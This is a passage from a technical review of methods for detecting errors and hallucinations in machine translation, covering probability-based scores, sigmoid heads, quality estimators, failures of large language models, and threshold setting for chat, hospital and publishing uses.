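Boosted probability gave only a small gain on individual words. The researchers used DeltaLM to score other systems' translations in which people had marked each word as good or bad. The Matthews correlation rose from 0.138 for raw probability to 0.156 for boosted probability, compared with 0.165 for a trained estimator. Entropy scored 0.001, although it was one of the best internal scores for Aya 23. This is probably because entropy depends on the model's options at a step, regardless of which word is actually there. When a model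 scores its own output, that word is usually one of its more probable options, but another system may have written a word that the scoring model gives a very low probability.

Boosting can also make hallucinations harder to detect. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains, cars and other transport as "There we have it." After "There we", the dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which all continue the English phrase but are unrelated to the source. Boosting added their probabilities, which made the hallucination look more reliable. Across Whisper models of different sizes, the method worked better for those that translated better, which make fewer errors of this kind.

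### The sigmoid head

The second remedy changes how the model computes its confidence. A language model's output layer normally ends in a softmax function, which forces the probabilities of all tokens to add up to 1, so "begin" and "start" cannot both have 0.95. Dinh and Niehues added a second output layer, the sigmoid head, which scores each token independently:

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_v}}$$

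Here *z_v* is the raw score that the new layer gives token *v*. The original model is unchanged and still produces the translation. The new layer scores each token using that model's internal vectors, so it adds little computation.

Training uses the same text as the original model and needs no human ratings. At each step the human translator's word *y* is a positive example, and ten other tokens, the set *N*, are negative examples. The loss is

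$$-\log s(y) - \sum_{v \in N}\log\bigl(1 - s(v)\bigr)$$

The loss falls when the translator's word scores high and the negative examples score low. If "start" could be a negative example whenever the translator wrote "begin", the layer would again learn to give both words lower scores. The method therefore excludes the dominant tokens, which it finds with the same rule as boosted probability, and draws the negative examples from the remaining vocabulary, usually choosing common tokens more often. For DeltaLM on English–German, this exclusion raised the correlation with translation quality from 0.209 to 0.508.

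The table shows average correlations for Tower. In the first row, Tower scored its own translations, with xCOMET as the measure of quality. In the other two rows, Tower scored other systems' translations, which people had rated.

| Translations | Raw probability | Boosted probability | Sigmoid head | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, nine target languages | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.560 |
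| Other systems', general text | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Other systems', biomedical text | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement for Tower came from boosting, and the sigmoid head added a little more. CometKiwi did best on general text, but it has advantages there. It belongs to the same family of metrics as xCOMET, which helps it in the first row, and it was trained on data from earlier WMT competitions. On biomedical text, both probability methods beat it clearly. This is useful evidence for fields where nobody has collected ratings to train an estimator.

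The sigmoid head's results on individual words are harder to interpret. On the same marked words as in the 2025 study, its cross-entropy loss with DeltaLM was 0.329, compared with 1.362 for raw probability and 0.332 for a trained estimator (lower is better). This loss depends on calibration as well as detection. If one word in ten were bad, giving every word a score of 0.9 would produce a loss of 0.325 without detecting any errors. Much of the improvement over raw probability may therefore come from no longer giving low scores to correct synonyms.

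Like boosted probability, the method can miss an error when the model gives the wrong word a high probability. If "Thursday" is often a strong candidate for *Dienstag*, the rule excludes it from the negative examples in those sentences, which are the ones where the layer most needs training to mark it as wrong. The method is also harder to apply to large models, because Dinh and Niehues wanted to train the new layer on the original model's training data, which few developers of such models publish. The extra layer enlarged Tower by about 2%, but it enlarged DeltaLM, a smaller model with a large vocabulary, by 31%.

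### Trained estimators on the same errors

Quality estimators trained on marked errors find small errors better than any internal score does, provided that users can adjust how cautious the estimators are. By default, xCOMET gives each word an error grade or marks no error, and it marks few words. On English–Italian translations by mBART-50, editors had changed 51% to 60% of the words that xCOMET's two versions marked, but the two versions found only 26% to 32% of all the changed words. Variation under dropout, at its best threshold, found more of the changed words, but only 34% of the words it marked had been changed.

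Sarti and colleagues added up xCOMET's probabilities for minor, major and critical errors and used the total as a continuous score. This raised the larger version's average precision from 0.43 to 0.56 on mBART-50 and from 0.09 to 0.16 on Aya 23. Both results are well above the best internal score, though 0.16 is still low. In the more thorough annotations of *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, xCOMET-XXL and a GPT-4o-based evaluator covered only 33% to 44% of the errors.

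Newer estimators also report how serious an error is. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a version of Google's language model Gemma 3 to write out each wrong passage with its severity and category. The model also copies some of the surrounding text to show which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong. It found errors about as accurately as xCOMET. A token probability cannot supply the severity or category of an error, which are useful to someone who cares more about wrong numbers than awkward phrasing.

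Improving error detectors may require better labels. *North Small Translate* (2026) trained a detector on human labels alone, but the detector barely improved on the untrained model, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent. The paper instead used a strong language model to mark the errors in real translations and trained on those labels.

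## Severe failures when a large language model translates

Large language models mostly make small translation errors, but their rare severe failures include some that dedicated translation models do not produce. A general-purpose model translates only when prompted to, so it may also refuse, answer in the wrong language or add an unrequested explanation. Such output is often fluent, and the model may assign it a high probability.

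### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with four dedicated multilingual models on translation from English into 31 languages. They took sentences that all five models translated acceptably and made small changes to them, such as a misspelling, a stray word at the start or a wrong capital letter. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no overlap with the human translation.

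ChatGPT failed at least once in 14 of the 31 languages, though its average rate was below 0.2% even in the worst group. When asked to translate into Vietnamese, it once replied in Vietnamese that the source was an English sentence and could not be translated. When asked for Lithuanian, it wrote out an instruction to translate the sentence. It also made the older kind of error, a translation unrelated to its source, when it turned a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin into a Croatian one about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance. But it never produced the repeated characters that were common in the dedicated models' failures.

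Most of the failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation. They used ChatGPT's default settings, under which the model sometimes samples an improbable token, so some of these failures may have had low probabilities. They had no access to the model's internal quantities, so they left ChatGPT out of their larger study of hallucinations on unaltered text.

### The Alibaba benchmark

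Researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University later collected failures from newer models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, define a hallucination as any output that departs from either the source or the instruction to translate. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong language | Output in Chinese when the prompt asked for Japanese |
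| Untranslated text | An English chat message returned as tidier English instead of Chinese |
| Added content | "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" becomes a purchase on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
| Repetition | A correct translation followed by one Chinese character over and over |

A faithful translation into the wrong language is useless to the reader, but it is not a hallucination under the definition used here, because its content still comes from the source.

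To find failures, the researchers had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 widely used languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three other language models evaluated each translation. Professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of these models flagged as failures and confirmed 5,435, or about one in 3,000 translations. The failure rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for sources shorter than 50 characters, and it rose again for long ones.

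Wu and colleagues then had 17 models released between October 2024 and September 2025 translate the source sentences of those 5,435 failures. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 33.2%. Most of the others failed on no more than about 58%, and Seed-X-PPO, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, failed on 84%. Every source had already caused at least one model to fail, so these rates show how often a model fails on sentences known to be difficult, not how often it fails in ordinary use. They are about a thousand times higher than the confirmed rate in the original pool.

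Comparisons between the 17 models also need care. The benchmark includes failures by four of them, and those four are likely to repeat their own mistakes because the researchers used deterministic settings both to collect the failures and to test the models. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also the judges. The paper reports that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of the benchmark. But the benchmark contains only failures that the same judges had already flagged, so this agreement is little help in estimating how often they flag a good translation.

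In the paper's example of wrong-language output, the source is "Small arms" followed by two dates. The paper counts the output as Chinese, but it is also correct Japanese, written with exactly the same characters. Language identification is unreliable on such short text, so some of the failures on short sources may be labelling errors.

The mix of failures varied by model. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while added content made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's. Models mostly confused related languages or scripts, for example by writing Spanish instead of Portuguese.

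### Is a wrong-language translation improbable?

A good translation into the wrong language may have a normal sequence log-probability. Once a model has begun a sentence in Spanish, more Spanish words are likely to follow, even if the prompt specified another language. Only the switch needs to be improbable, as with the first word or two of a stock sentence. LaBSE would probably miss the error too, because it matches meaning across languages, and it would give a source copied unchanged a perfect similarity score.

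Even the switch to the wrong language may not have a low probability. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined the steps at which Qwen3-8B had a wrong-language token among its candidates while translating. That token was the most probable candidate at 57% of these steps, and a token in the right language was nearly always among the top three.

Part of the cause lies in how the model computes its scores. Before the scores become probabilities, token *v* gets

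$$\text{score}(v) = \|h\|\;\|e_v\|\;\cos(h, e_v)$$

where *h* is the model's internal vector at that step and *e_v* is the token's own vector. The cosine measures how well the two directions match. If two tokens match equally well, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from lower-resource languages. A Chinese word in a Hebrew sentence can thus gain probability for a reason unrelated to the source. This bias can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

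Zhang and colleagues also counted translations with at least one character from an unintended script. Unintended Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% by GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% by a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. A single foreign word may have a low probability, but averaging over the sentence will hide it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that, in answers to general requests, the model's probability was spread much more widely at the point where the language switched. However, average entropy was similar for responses with and without a switch. The paper did not test translation specifically.

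### Refusals, explanations and invented content

A model trained to refuse some requests can assign high probability to a refusal, even when it was asked to translate. Suppose a refusal has 25 tokens, the first with probability 0.3 and the others with 0.97. Its sequence log-probability is −0.08, while a correct translation of the same length with every token at 0.8 scores −0.22. Ranking by likelihood would therefore mark the correct translation as more likely to be an error than the refusal.

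An introduction such as "Here is a possible translation in Italian:" can even raise the score. In an invented example, a 20-token translation has an average log-probability of −0.25, and adding ten introductory tokens, each with probability 0.98, raises the average to −0.17. Research on a model's internals supports the idea that such phrases are not a sign of doubt.

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features. They found a few features that help the model start translating. Strengthening one of them cut the rate of unfaithful output, which included refusals, empty answers and text in the wrong language, from 19% to 10% for English–Chinese and from 42% to 29% for English–Arabic. Disabling the most consistent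 features in one layer raised the English–Chinese rate by 48 percentage points. Strengthening the features also made the model write more introductory phrases, so these phrases seem to go with translating properly. The experiment suggests that many failures in this small model happen because it never starts to translate, but it does not show how much probability the model assigned to the failed output.

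Repetition should be hard to detect for the same reason as in dedicated models, which is that the model appears more confident as the loop gets longer. If the same translation, scoring −0.25, continues into 1,000 repeated characters with a probability of 0.99 each, its score rises to about −0.015.

Invented content is the hardest case to predict. A completely unrelated sentence, like the Croatian one, is closest to the fully detached hallucinations that likelihood detected well in small models, so a low score is plausible. An added "on Tmall" is only a few tokens, and even if they are improbable, they barely lower the average, as with a small error.

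### Detectors tried on commercial translations

In their work on commercial translation, Vasileva and Sim sorted what they call overgenerations into four types. Oscillatory ones repeat words. Detached ones have almost no content from the source, and they include refusals, which in this data mostly concerned swearing, threats or copyrighted text. Partially detached ones contain a translation plus other material, such as an introductory phrase. Minimally detached ones add only a couple of plausible words. Vasileva and Sim did not test log-probability.

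Besides the word-alignment check, they tried a quality estimator that they had trained first on about 850,000 rated translations, some by language models, and then on synthetic overgenerations. A combined detector flagged a translation if either method did. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

| Test set | Overgenerations | Quality estimator | Word alignment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
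| WMT24 output, mostly refusals and comments | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.81, 1.00 |
| Examples from in-house development | 239 of 955 | 0.98, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.75 |
| Examples from automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 1.00, 0.36 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Short additions, English–Italian | 22 of 197 | 1.00, 0.18 | 0.22, 0.77 | 0.22, 0.77 |

Obvious overgenerations were easy to find in the WMT24 output. However, that set included only translations that human annotators had scored 100 or at most 10 out of 100, so it leaves out most ordinary errors, which could cause false alarms. The quality estimator rarely raised a false alarm but missed most short additions. It also missed 78% of a synthetic set of introductory phrases, while the alignment check caught all of them. The estimator probably missed these phrases because a good translation followed each one and it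 rated the output as a whole.

Some additions improve a translation. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and another translation rendered "Al's was around the corner" as a sentence about Al's shop. Vasileva and Sim had no automatic way to separate such clarifications from inventions.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence

Companies often adapt a language model to translation by supervised fine-tuning, or training it further on example translations. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changes the link between confidence and quality. The study fine-tuned six models on three tasks, including English–Afrikaans translation, and tested twelve confidence scores. It evaluated the scores with the prediction–rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) and measured translation quality by overlap with a human translation.

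The table shows how the ratio for sequence log-probability changed on English–Afrikaans, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Change after fine-tuning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.209 | 0.010 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.335 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | 0.107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | 0.065 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.155 | 0.057 |

Sequence log-probability became a better predictor of translation quality in five of the six models, but in two of those the change was no larger than the variation between runs. BART's gain is also easy to explain, since a model that has not yet learned to translate produces mostly poor translations, which leaves little variation in quality to predict.

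The paper's main result looks less favourable, but the count behind it seems to depend largely on how the scores are signed. Over all tasks, models and scores, the ratio fell in 112 cases and rose in 104, and the paper concludes from this that the direction of change is unpredictable. Some scores, such as entropy, are high when the model is uncertain, and the paper does not reverse them. When BART's log-probability improved by 0.209 on translation, its entropy therefore appeared to get worse by 0.208, although both changes mean that confidence tracked quality better. With several scores of each kind, we would expect a nearly even split even if most of them improved.

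Average log-probability tended to rise with each round of training, whether or not the output improved. Between the first round and the end of training, Qwen 2.5's confidence rose while quality fell for 30% of its Afrikaans translations, and fell while quality rose for 14%. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning could therefore flag too few translations afterwards. *Confident in a Confidence Score* does not separate refusals, wrong-language output or invented content from ordinary errors, so it cannot show which failures became easier or harder to detect.

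### Whether the older results carry over

No published study appears to have measured sequence log-probability separately for each of these kinds of failure in a large language model. The results from small translation models have therefore not been shown to carry over.

The closest studies do not test whether a large language model's likelihood can detect its severe translation failures. Marashian and colleagues tested token probabilities on individual wrong words in output from Aya 23 and Llama 3. Zaranis and colleagues tested source contribution, not likelihood, on a few dozen hallucinations.

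There are reasons to expect large language models to behave differently. The older models were trained only on parallel text and chose their output by beam search. Language models learn from general text, then from instructions and human preferences, and usually generate one token at a time without beam search. Their failures also include fluent refusals and explanations, which were absent from the German–English data.

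The Alibaba benchmark would make a direct test fairly easy to run. At one failure in 3,000 translations, collecting 500 failures from random text would take about 1.5 million translations. On the benchmark's sources, every model tested failed at least a third of the time. Several of those models are open, so researchers could record the probability of each token and compare the scores by type of failure.

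## Choosing a detector by the errors that matter

No detector does well on every kind of error, so the choice depends on which errors would do the most harm. The table compares six families of detector on six kinds of problem. Numbers are AUROC on German–English translations unless the cell gives another language. Results come from Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues unless the cell names another study. The *HalOmi* figures use that dataset's extended AUROC, and those for hallucinations cover all kinds together. "Untested" marks a pairing that none of these studies measured.

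| Problem | Sequence log-probability | Source contribution | Attention patterns | Distance from training data | Quality estimation | Sentence comparison (LaBSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | Poor, even word by word: Marashian and colleagues | Poor: Dale and colleagues | Poor: Sarti and colleagues | Poor: Vashurin and colleagues | Best available, but misses many: Sarti and colleagues | Poor: Dale and colleagues |
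| Omission | Near guessing in most directions: *HalOmi* | Good per source token, useless per output token: *HalOmi* | Fair, 0.65 to 0.74: *HalOmi* | Untested | Fair to good, 0.67 to 0.80: *HalOmi* | Disputed: 0.64 in *HalOmi*, 0.72 in *OTTAWA* |
| Repetition | Weak, 0.71; worse than guessing on Nepali | Weak, 0.71 | Good, 0.86; 0.90 on Nepali | Untested | Best, 0.93 | Good, 0.85; 0.92 on Nepali |
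| Strong detachment | Fair, 0.80 | Fair, 0.74 | Fair, 0.79 | Untested | Fair, 0.82 | Best, 0.90 |
| Full detachment | Strong, 0.96; contradicted on unfamiliar text by Xu and colleagues | Strong, 0.98; near guessing for Llama 2 into Russian: Zaranis and colleagues | Strong, 0.97; contradicted across 18 directions by *HalOmi*, 0.53 | Untested | Mixed: 0.88 for CometKiwi; 0.66 for COMET-QE in Dale and colleagues | Strong, 0.99; 0.66 for low-resource languages in *HalOmi* |
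| Unfamiliar input | Unreliable: Ren and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Strong, except on legal text: Ren and colleagues | Untested | Untested |

Most of the strong results come from one German–English model with 77 million parameters. Full detachment is the easiest error to catch in that model's output, but every family of detectors that caught it well did much worse in some other language or on some other text. A translation of unfamiliar input may still be good, so distance from the training data is a poor reason to reject a particular translation, though it can show which texts to test first.

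### A procedure

1. List the errors that would be costly, with an example of each, and the errors that readers could tolerate. "Bad translations" is too broad a target, because a wrong dose and a stock sentence about hotel staff need different detectors.
2. Check what access to the model exists. A service that returns only text leaves external detectors and simple text rules. Token probabilities add sequence log-probability. Source contribution and attention require the model's internals, and distance also requires training text or a substitute for it.
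3. Check language coverage. An external detector can fail in languages missing from its training data, as the entailment detector did. Internal detectors need no such training, but their scores shift between language pairs, so each pair needs its own threshold.
4. Set the threshold on clean text from the usual field, translated by the same model with the same search settings.
5. Test the detector on labelled examples of each costly error. These should be the system's own mistakes, since detectors rank differently on errors that researchers provoke.

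In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), Garland and Berger, who work at translation firms, give practical advice on the last step. They studied quality estimators, but most of their method applies to any score. Their preliminary tests suggest using at least about 50 translations with errors and 50 without. The sample should match the real work in language pair, subject and type of text, and should come from the same translation system.

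Fifty examples are hard to find when the error is rare. If one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, a random sample would need about 50,000 translations to contain 50. Labelling only the translations flagged by at least one of several different detectors takes less work, and the German–English set was built this way. But such a sample lacks the errors that every detector missed, so recall measured on it is too high. Labelling some random unflagged translations as well shows roughly how common the missed errors are.

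### Setting the threshold

For sequence log-probability, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend starting with a cut-off near the lowest 0.4% of scores on clean, familiar text. A sample of 10,000 translations is enough to set this cut-off, although only about 40 fall below it.

The researchers chose 0.4% because they expected the hallucination rate in their clean data to be near the lower end of the rates that earlier studies had reported. The cut-off determines how many translations it flags in similar text, but not what share of the errors it catches. A system that hallucinates in 1% of its translations would produce 1,000 hallucinations in 100,000 translations, and a cut-off that flags 400 translations would miss at least 600 of those hallucinations.

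Garland and Berger describe three other ways to choose, each starting from a labelled sample sorted from worst score to best.

If people can review only a fixed share of the output, the threshold is the score that separates that share from the rest. The number of errors scoring above it estimates how many will reach readers. If the limit is on the number of remaining errors, the user flags translations from the lowest score upward until few enough errors are left unflagged, and the amount flagged is the reviewers' workload. Both calculations assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

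The third way weighs costs. A looser threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the extra recall is worth having as long as the gain in recall for each point of false positive rate is at least

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}} \times \frac{\text{number of good translations}}{\text{number of bad translations}}$$

In their example, a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and there are five good translations for every bad one. The result is 0.5, so one more point of false positive rate must add at least half a point of recall to be worthwhile. For an error that affects one translation in 1,000, the same costs give a result of about 100, which justifies only a very strict threshold. A missed error would have to cost about 2,000 times as much as a false alarm for the result to be 0.5 again.

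A threshold needs rechecking whenever the translation model changes. Garland and Berger measured how well CometKiwi found Chinese–English translations with any error, using output from three systems in a 2023 competition. Its AUROC was 0.794 for the weakest system and 0.657 for the strongest. They attribute such drops to the subtler errors that better systems make.

The same test included prismSrc, which scores a translation by the probability that a separate multilingual translation model assigns to it. Its AUROC was lower than CometKiwi's for all six systems tested, three Chinese–English and three English–German. On the weakest Chinese–English system, however, prismSrc was better at picking out translations without errors, while CometKiwi was better at picking out those with errors. A single AUROC may not show such a difference, so users should compare detectors near the threshold they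 intend to use.

### Combining detectors

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend flagging a translation if either sequence log-probability or COMET-QE gives it a poor score. COMET-QE was better at finding repetitions, and sequence log-probability was better at finding detached output. CometKiwi detects both problems better than COMET-QE does, so it is a natural replacement today.

Suppose sequence log-probability catches 90 of 100 fully detached hallucinations and 20 of 100 repetitions, while a quality estimator catches 30 of the detached hallucinations and 80 of the repetitions. Flagging every translation that either detector flags catches at least 90 detached hallucinations and 80 repetitions. Flagging only the translations that both flag catches at most 30 and 20. The first rule produces more false alarms, but if each detector flags 0.4% of the output, the two together flag at most 0.8%.

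Another option is to add up the detectors' scores, which is how Himmi and colleagues got their best German–English results. Separate thresholds let a user tighten one without affecting the other, and they help a reviewer know what to look for by showing which detector flagged the translation.

Simple checks can catch some errors without a statistical detector. A repeated-phrase rule catches obvious loops, a text comparison catches copied sources, and a language identifier catches most output in the wrong language. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest simple yes-or-no rules where false alarms are a serious problem. Such rules miss many errors, so they work best alongside another detector.

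### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 translations are fully detached hallucinations and that a detector catches 90 of them. On the German–English set, sequence log-probability has a false positive rate of 4.62% at this recall, and LaBSE has 0.52%. Applying these rates to the other 99,900 translations gives the following:

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are fully detached |
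|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 90 | About 4,600 | 1.9% |
| LaBSE | 90 | About 520 | 15% |

Some of these false alarms would be other errors, such as partial hallucinations, so reviewing them would still be useful. False alarm rates should also be lower in practice, because the correct translations in this test set are unusually difficult.

For sequence log-probability, we can estimate how much lower. The threshold behind the 4.62% flags about 260 of the 3,415 labelled translations. Nearly 500 of them score below the 0.4% cut-off, so this threshold must be stricter. It would therefore flag fewer than 400 of 100,000 translations in ordinary output from the same model, counting both good and bad ones.

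Recall would probably fall too, because the set over-represents the very lowest log-probabilities, and so the hallucinations that this detector finds most easily.

No similar estimate exists for LaBSE, which was not used to choose the set. The ninefold difference in false alarms may therefore shrink or disappear in ordinary use, and only a test on the system's own output can show which detector raises fewer false alarms there.

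### Thresholds with guaranteed error rates

A threshold chosen on a sample might do worse on new text. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns the results on a labelled sample into a guarantee about new cases. The guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the sample, meaning roughly that both come from the same source in no particular order.

Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied the method to COMET's predictions of human ratings. They wanted an interval around each prediction that would contain the human rating 90% of the time. The basic method has three steps:

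1. Predict the ratings of a labelled sample, and divide each prediction's error by an estimate of its uncertainty.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed.
3. For a new translation, multiply its estimated uncertainty by that value, and extend the interval this far on either side of the prediction.

Intervals based on dropout alone contained the human rating only 24% of the time, compared with 90% after the correction. But the correction guarantees coverage only on average over all translations. For the worst translations, where a warning matters most, the corrected intervals contained the rating less than half the time.

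Calculating a separate value for each language pair worked well. For Tamil–English, it raised the share of ratings inside the interval from 81% to 90%. Calculating one for each quality level worked less well, probably because a system has to estimate a new translation's quality before it can pick the right value. The version of COMET in this test needs a human translation, so a live service could not use it.

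*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) also produced intervals for translation quality, in six language pairs, and confirmed that the method works best when the exchangeability assumption holds. A conformal method in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) chooses which tokens a translation model may sample next, so its guarantee applies to those sets of tokens, not to errors in the finished translation.

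More recent methods set a threshold for withholding output. One of them, conformal risk control, can limit how often the system releases an error, as a share of all its outputs. It accepts a threshold only if

$$\frac{\text{errors released in the sample} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of labelled examples and *α* is the limit. Even if the threshold releases no errors in the sample, the limit cannot be below 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing at most one released hallucination per 10,000 translations would therefore take at least 9,999 labelled translations.

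*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses this method to translate English into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. It also shows how much the detector's quality matters. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the limit is 1%, the system can release 96% of its output with a perfect detector but only 20% with a useless one.

An error-rate guarantee can fail when the type of text changes. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested language models on extracting information, answering questions and classifying text. Thresholds set on one dataset missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases when applied to another dataset where the model's error rate was above that target. A hospital could not assume that a threshold set on news translations would meet its target on patient leaflets.

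Separate thresholds can also leave some languages with much worse service. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a text classifier that handles a request automatically only if the conformal method leaves only one possible label. With one threshold for all languages, the share of requests handled automatically was 30 percentage points higher in English than in the language with the lowest share. With a threshold for each language, the gap grew to 51 points. On a second dataset, up to 24% of the automatic answers in one language were wrong, although the method was designed to include the right label 90% of the time. This can happen because the 90% target applies to all requests, including those left with several possible labels, and not to the automatic answers alone.

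No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have set a threshold with a guaranteed rate of hallucinations or small errors for translation between human languages. Existing methods could do this, but they would need many labelled translations from the same system and the same kind of text.

### A chat service that fears absurd output

A chat service can tolerate an awkward phrase, but users will notice an unrelated message about hotel staff or a word repeated fifty times. If the service runs a dedicated translation model, it can combine sequence log-probability with a repeated-phrase rule and a quality estimator, using the 0.4% cut-off as a starting point for log-probability. Very short messages need their own threshold because a single rare word can give a correct translation a bad score.

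The service can tolerate some false alarms because it can respond to a flag by generating new translations and choosing the best. In Guerreiro and colleagues' repair experiment, nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct after this step. Chat messages differ from clean training text, so the share of flagged messages may be well above or below 0.4%. If it is, engineers should label a sample of real messages before changing the threshold.

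If the service uses a large language model, sequence log-probability should not be the main safeguard. Refusals and long loops may have high probabilities, and nobody appears to have tested whether log-probability detects them. Identifying the output's language and comparing the output with the source are safer starting points.

### A hospital that fears a wrong dose

Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg of a medicine and the translation says 50 mg. The translation has twenty tokens. The wrong number has a probability of 0.4, and the other nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.9 each. The sequence log-probability, averaged over the tokens, is about −0.15. A correct translation of the same length, with every token at 0.85, scores about −0.16, so the dangerous translation gets a slightly better score.

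Even if the wrong number had a probability of only 0.01, the score would be −0.33, still above the −0.4 threshold in the earlier invented example. The number would need a probability of about 0.0025 to trigger a flag. A model that confuses two plausible doses is unlikely to assign the wrong one such a low probability. The problem may be worse in medical text, since Ren and colleagues' model was usually more confident on it than on familiar text.

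Checking each token's probability avoids the averaging, but in Marashian and colleagues' tests it detected wrong tokens only slightly better than guessing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that COMET-family metrics penalise wrong numbers and names too little. LaBSE would probably miss the error as well, because the two sentences differ in only one number.

A rule that compares the numbers and units in the source and the translation would catch this case. It would have to allow for differences such as "1.5" and "1,5", and it would miss a dropped "not" or an instruction to take tablets before meals instead of after. The hospital can use detectors as a second check, but a qualified translator should therefore check every translation that tells a patient what to take or do, even if no detector flags it.

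### A publisher with human post-editors

A publisher whose editors correct every sentence can still use a detector to direct their attention, particularly to omissions, which editors can miss when the translation reads smoothly. Contribution per source token suits this purpose if the publisher has access to the model's internals. Otherwise, word alignment is suitable.

If editors can read only part of the text, a quality estimator is the best starting point for finding small errors. Suppose a sample of 1,000 translated sentences contains 200 that need correction, and the worst-scoring 30% includes 120 of them. Reviewing the worst-scoring 30% of the whole text would then leave about eight faulty sentences in every 100. If the publisher can accept only four, editors would need to read further down the list, to the point where only 40 faulty sentences remain in the sample.

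The publisher also has to decide which errors count. Garland and Berger found errors in 799 of 1,177 Chinese–English segments from the best of their three systems when they counted even the most minor ones. A publisher that accepted no errors would have to send most of such a book to the editors.

The publisher can use editors' corrections as new labels at little extra cost if the editors also check some unflagged sentences. Editors differ in how much they change, so the publisher should agree with them on what needs correcting before using their edits to set a threshold.
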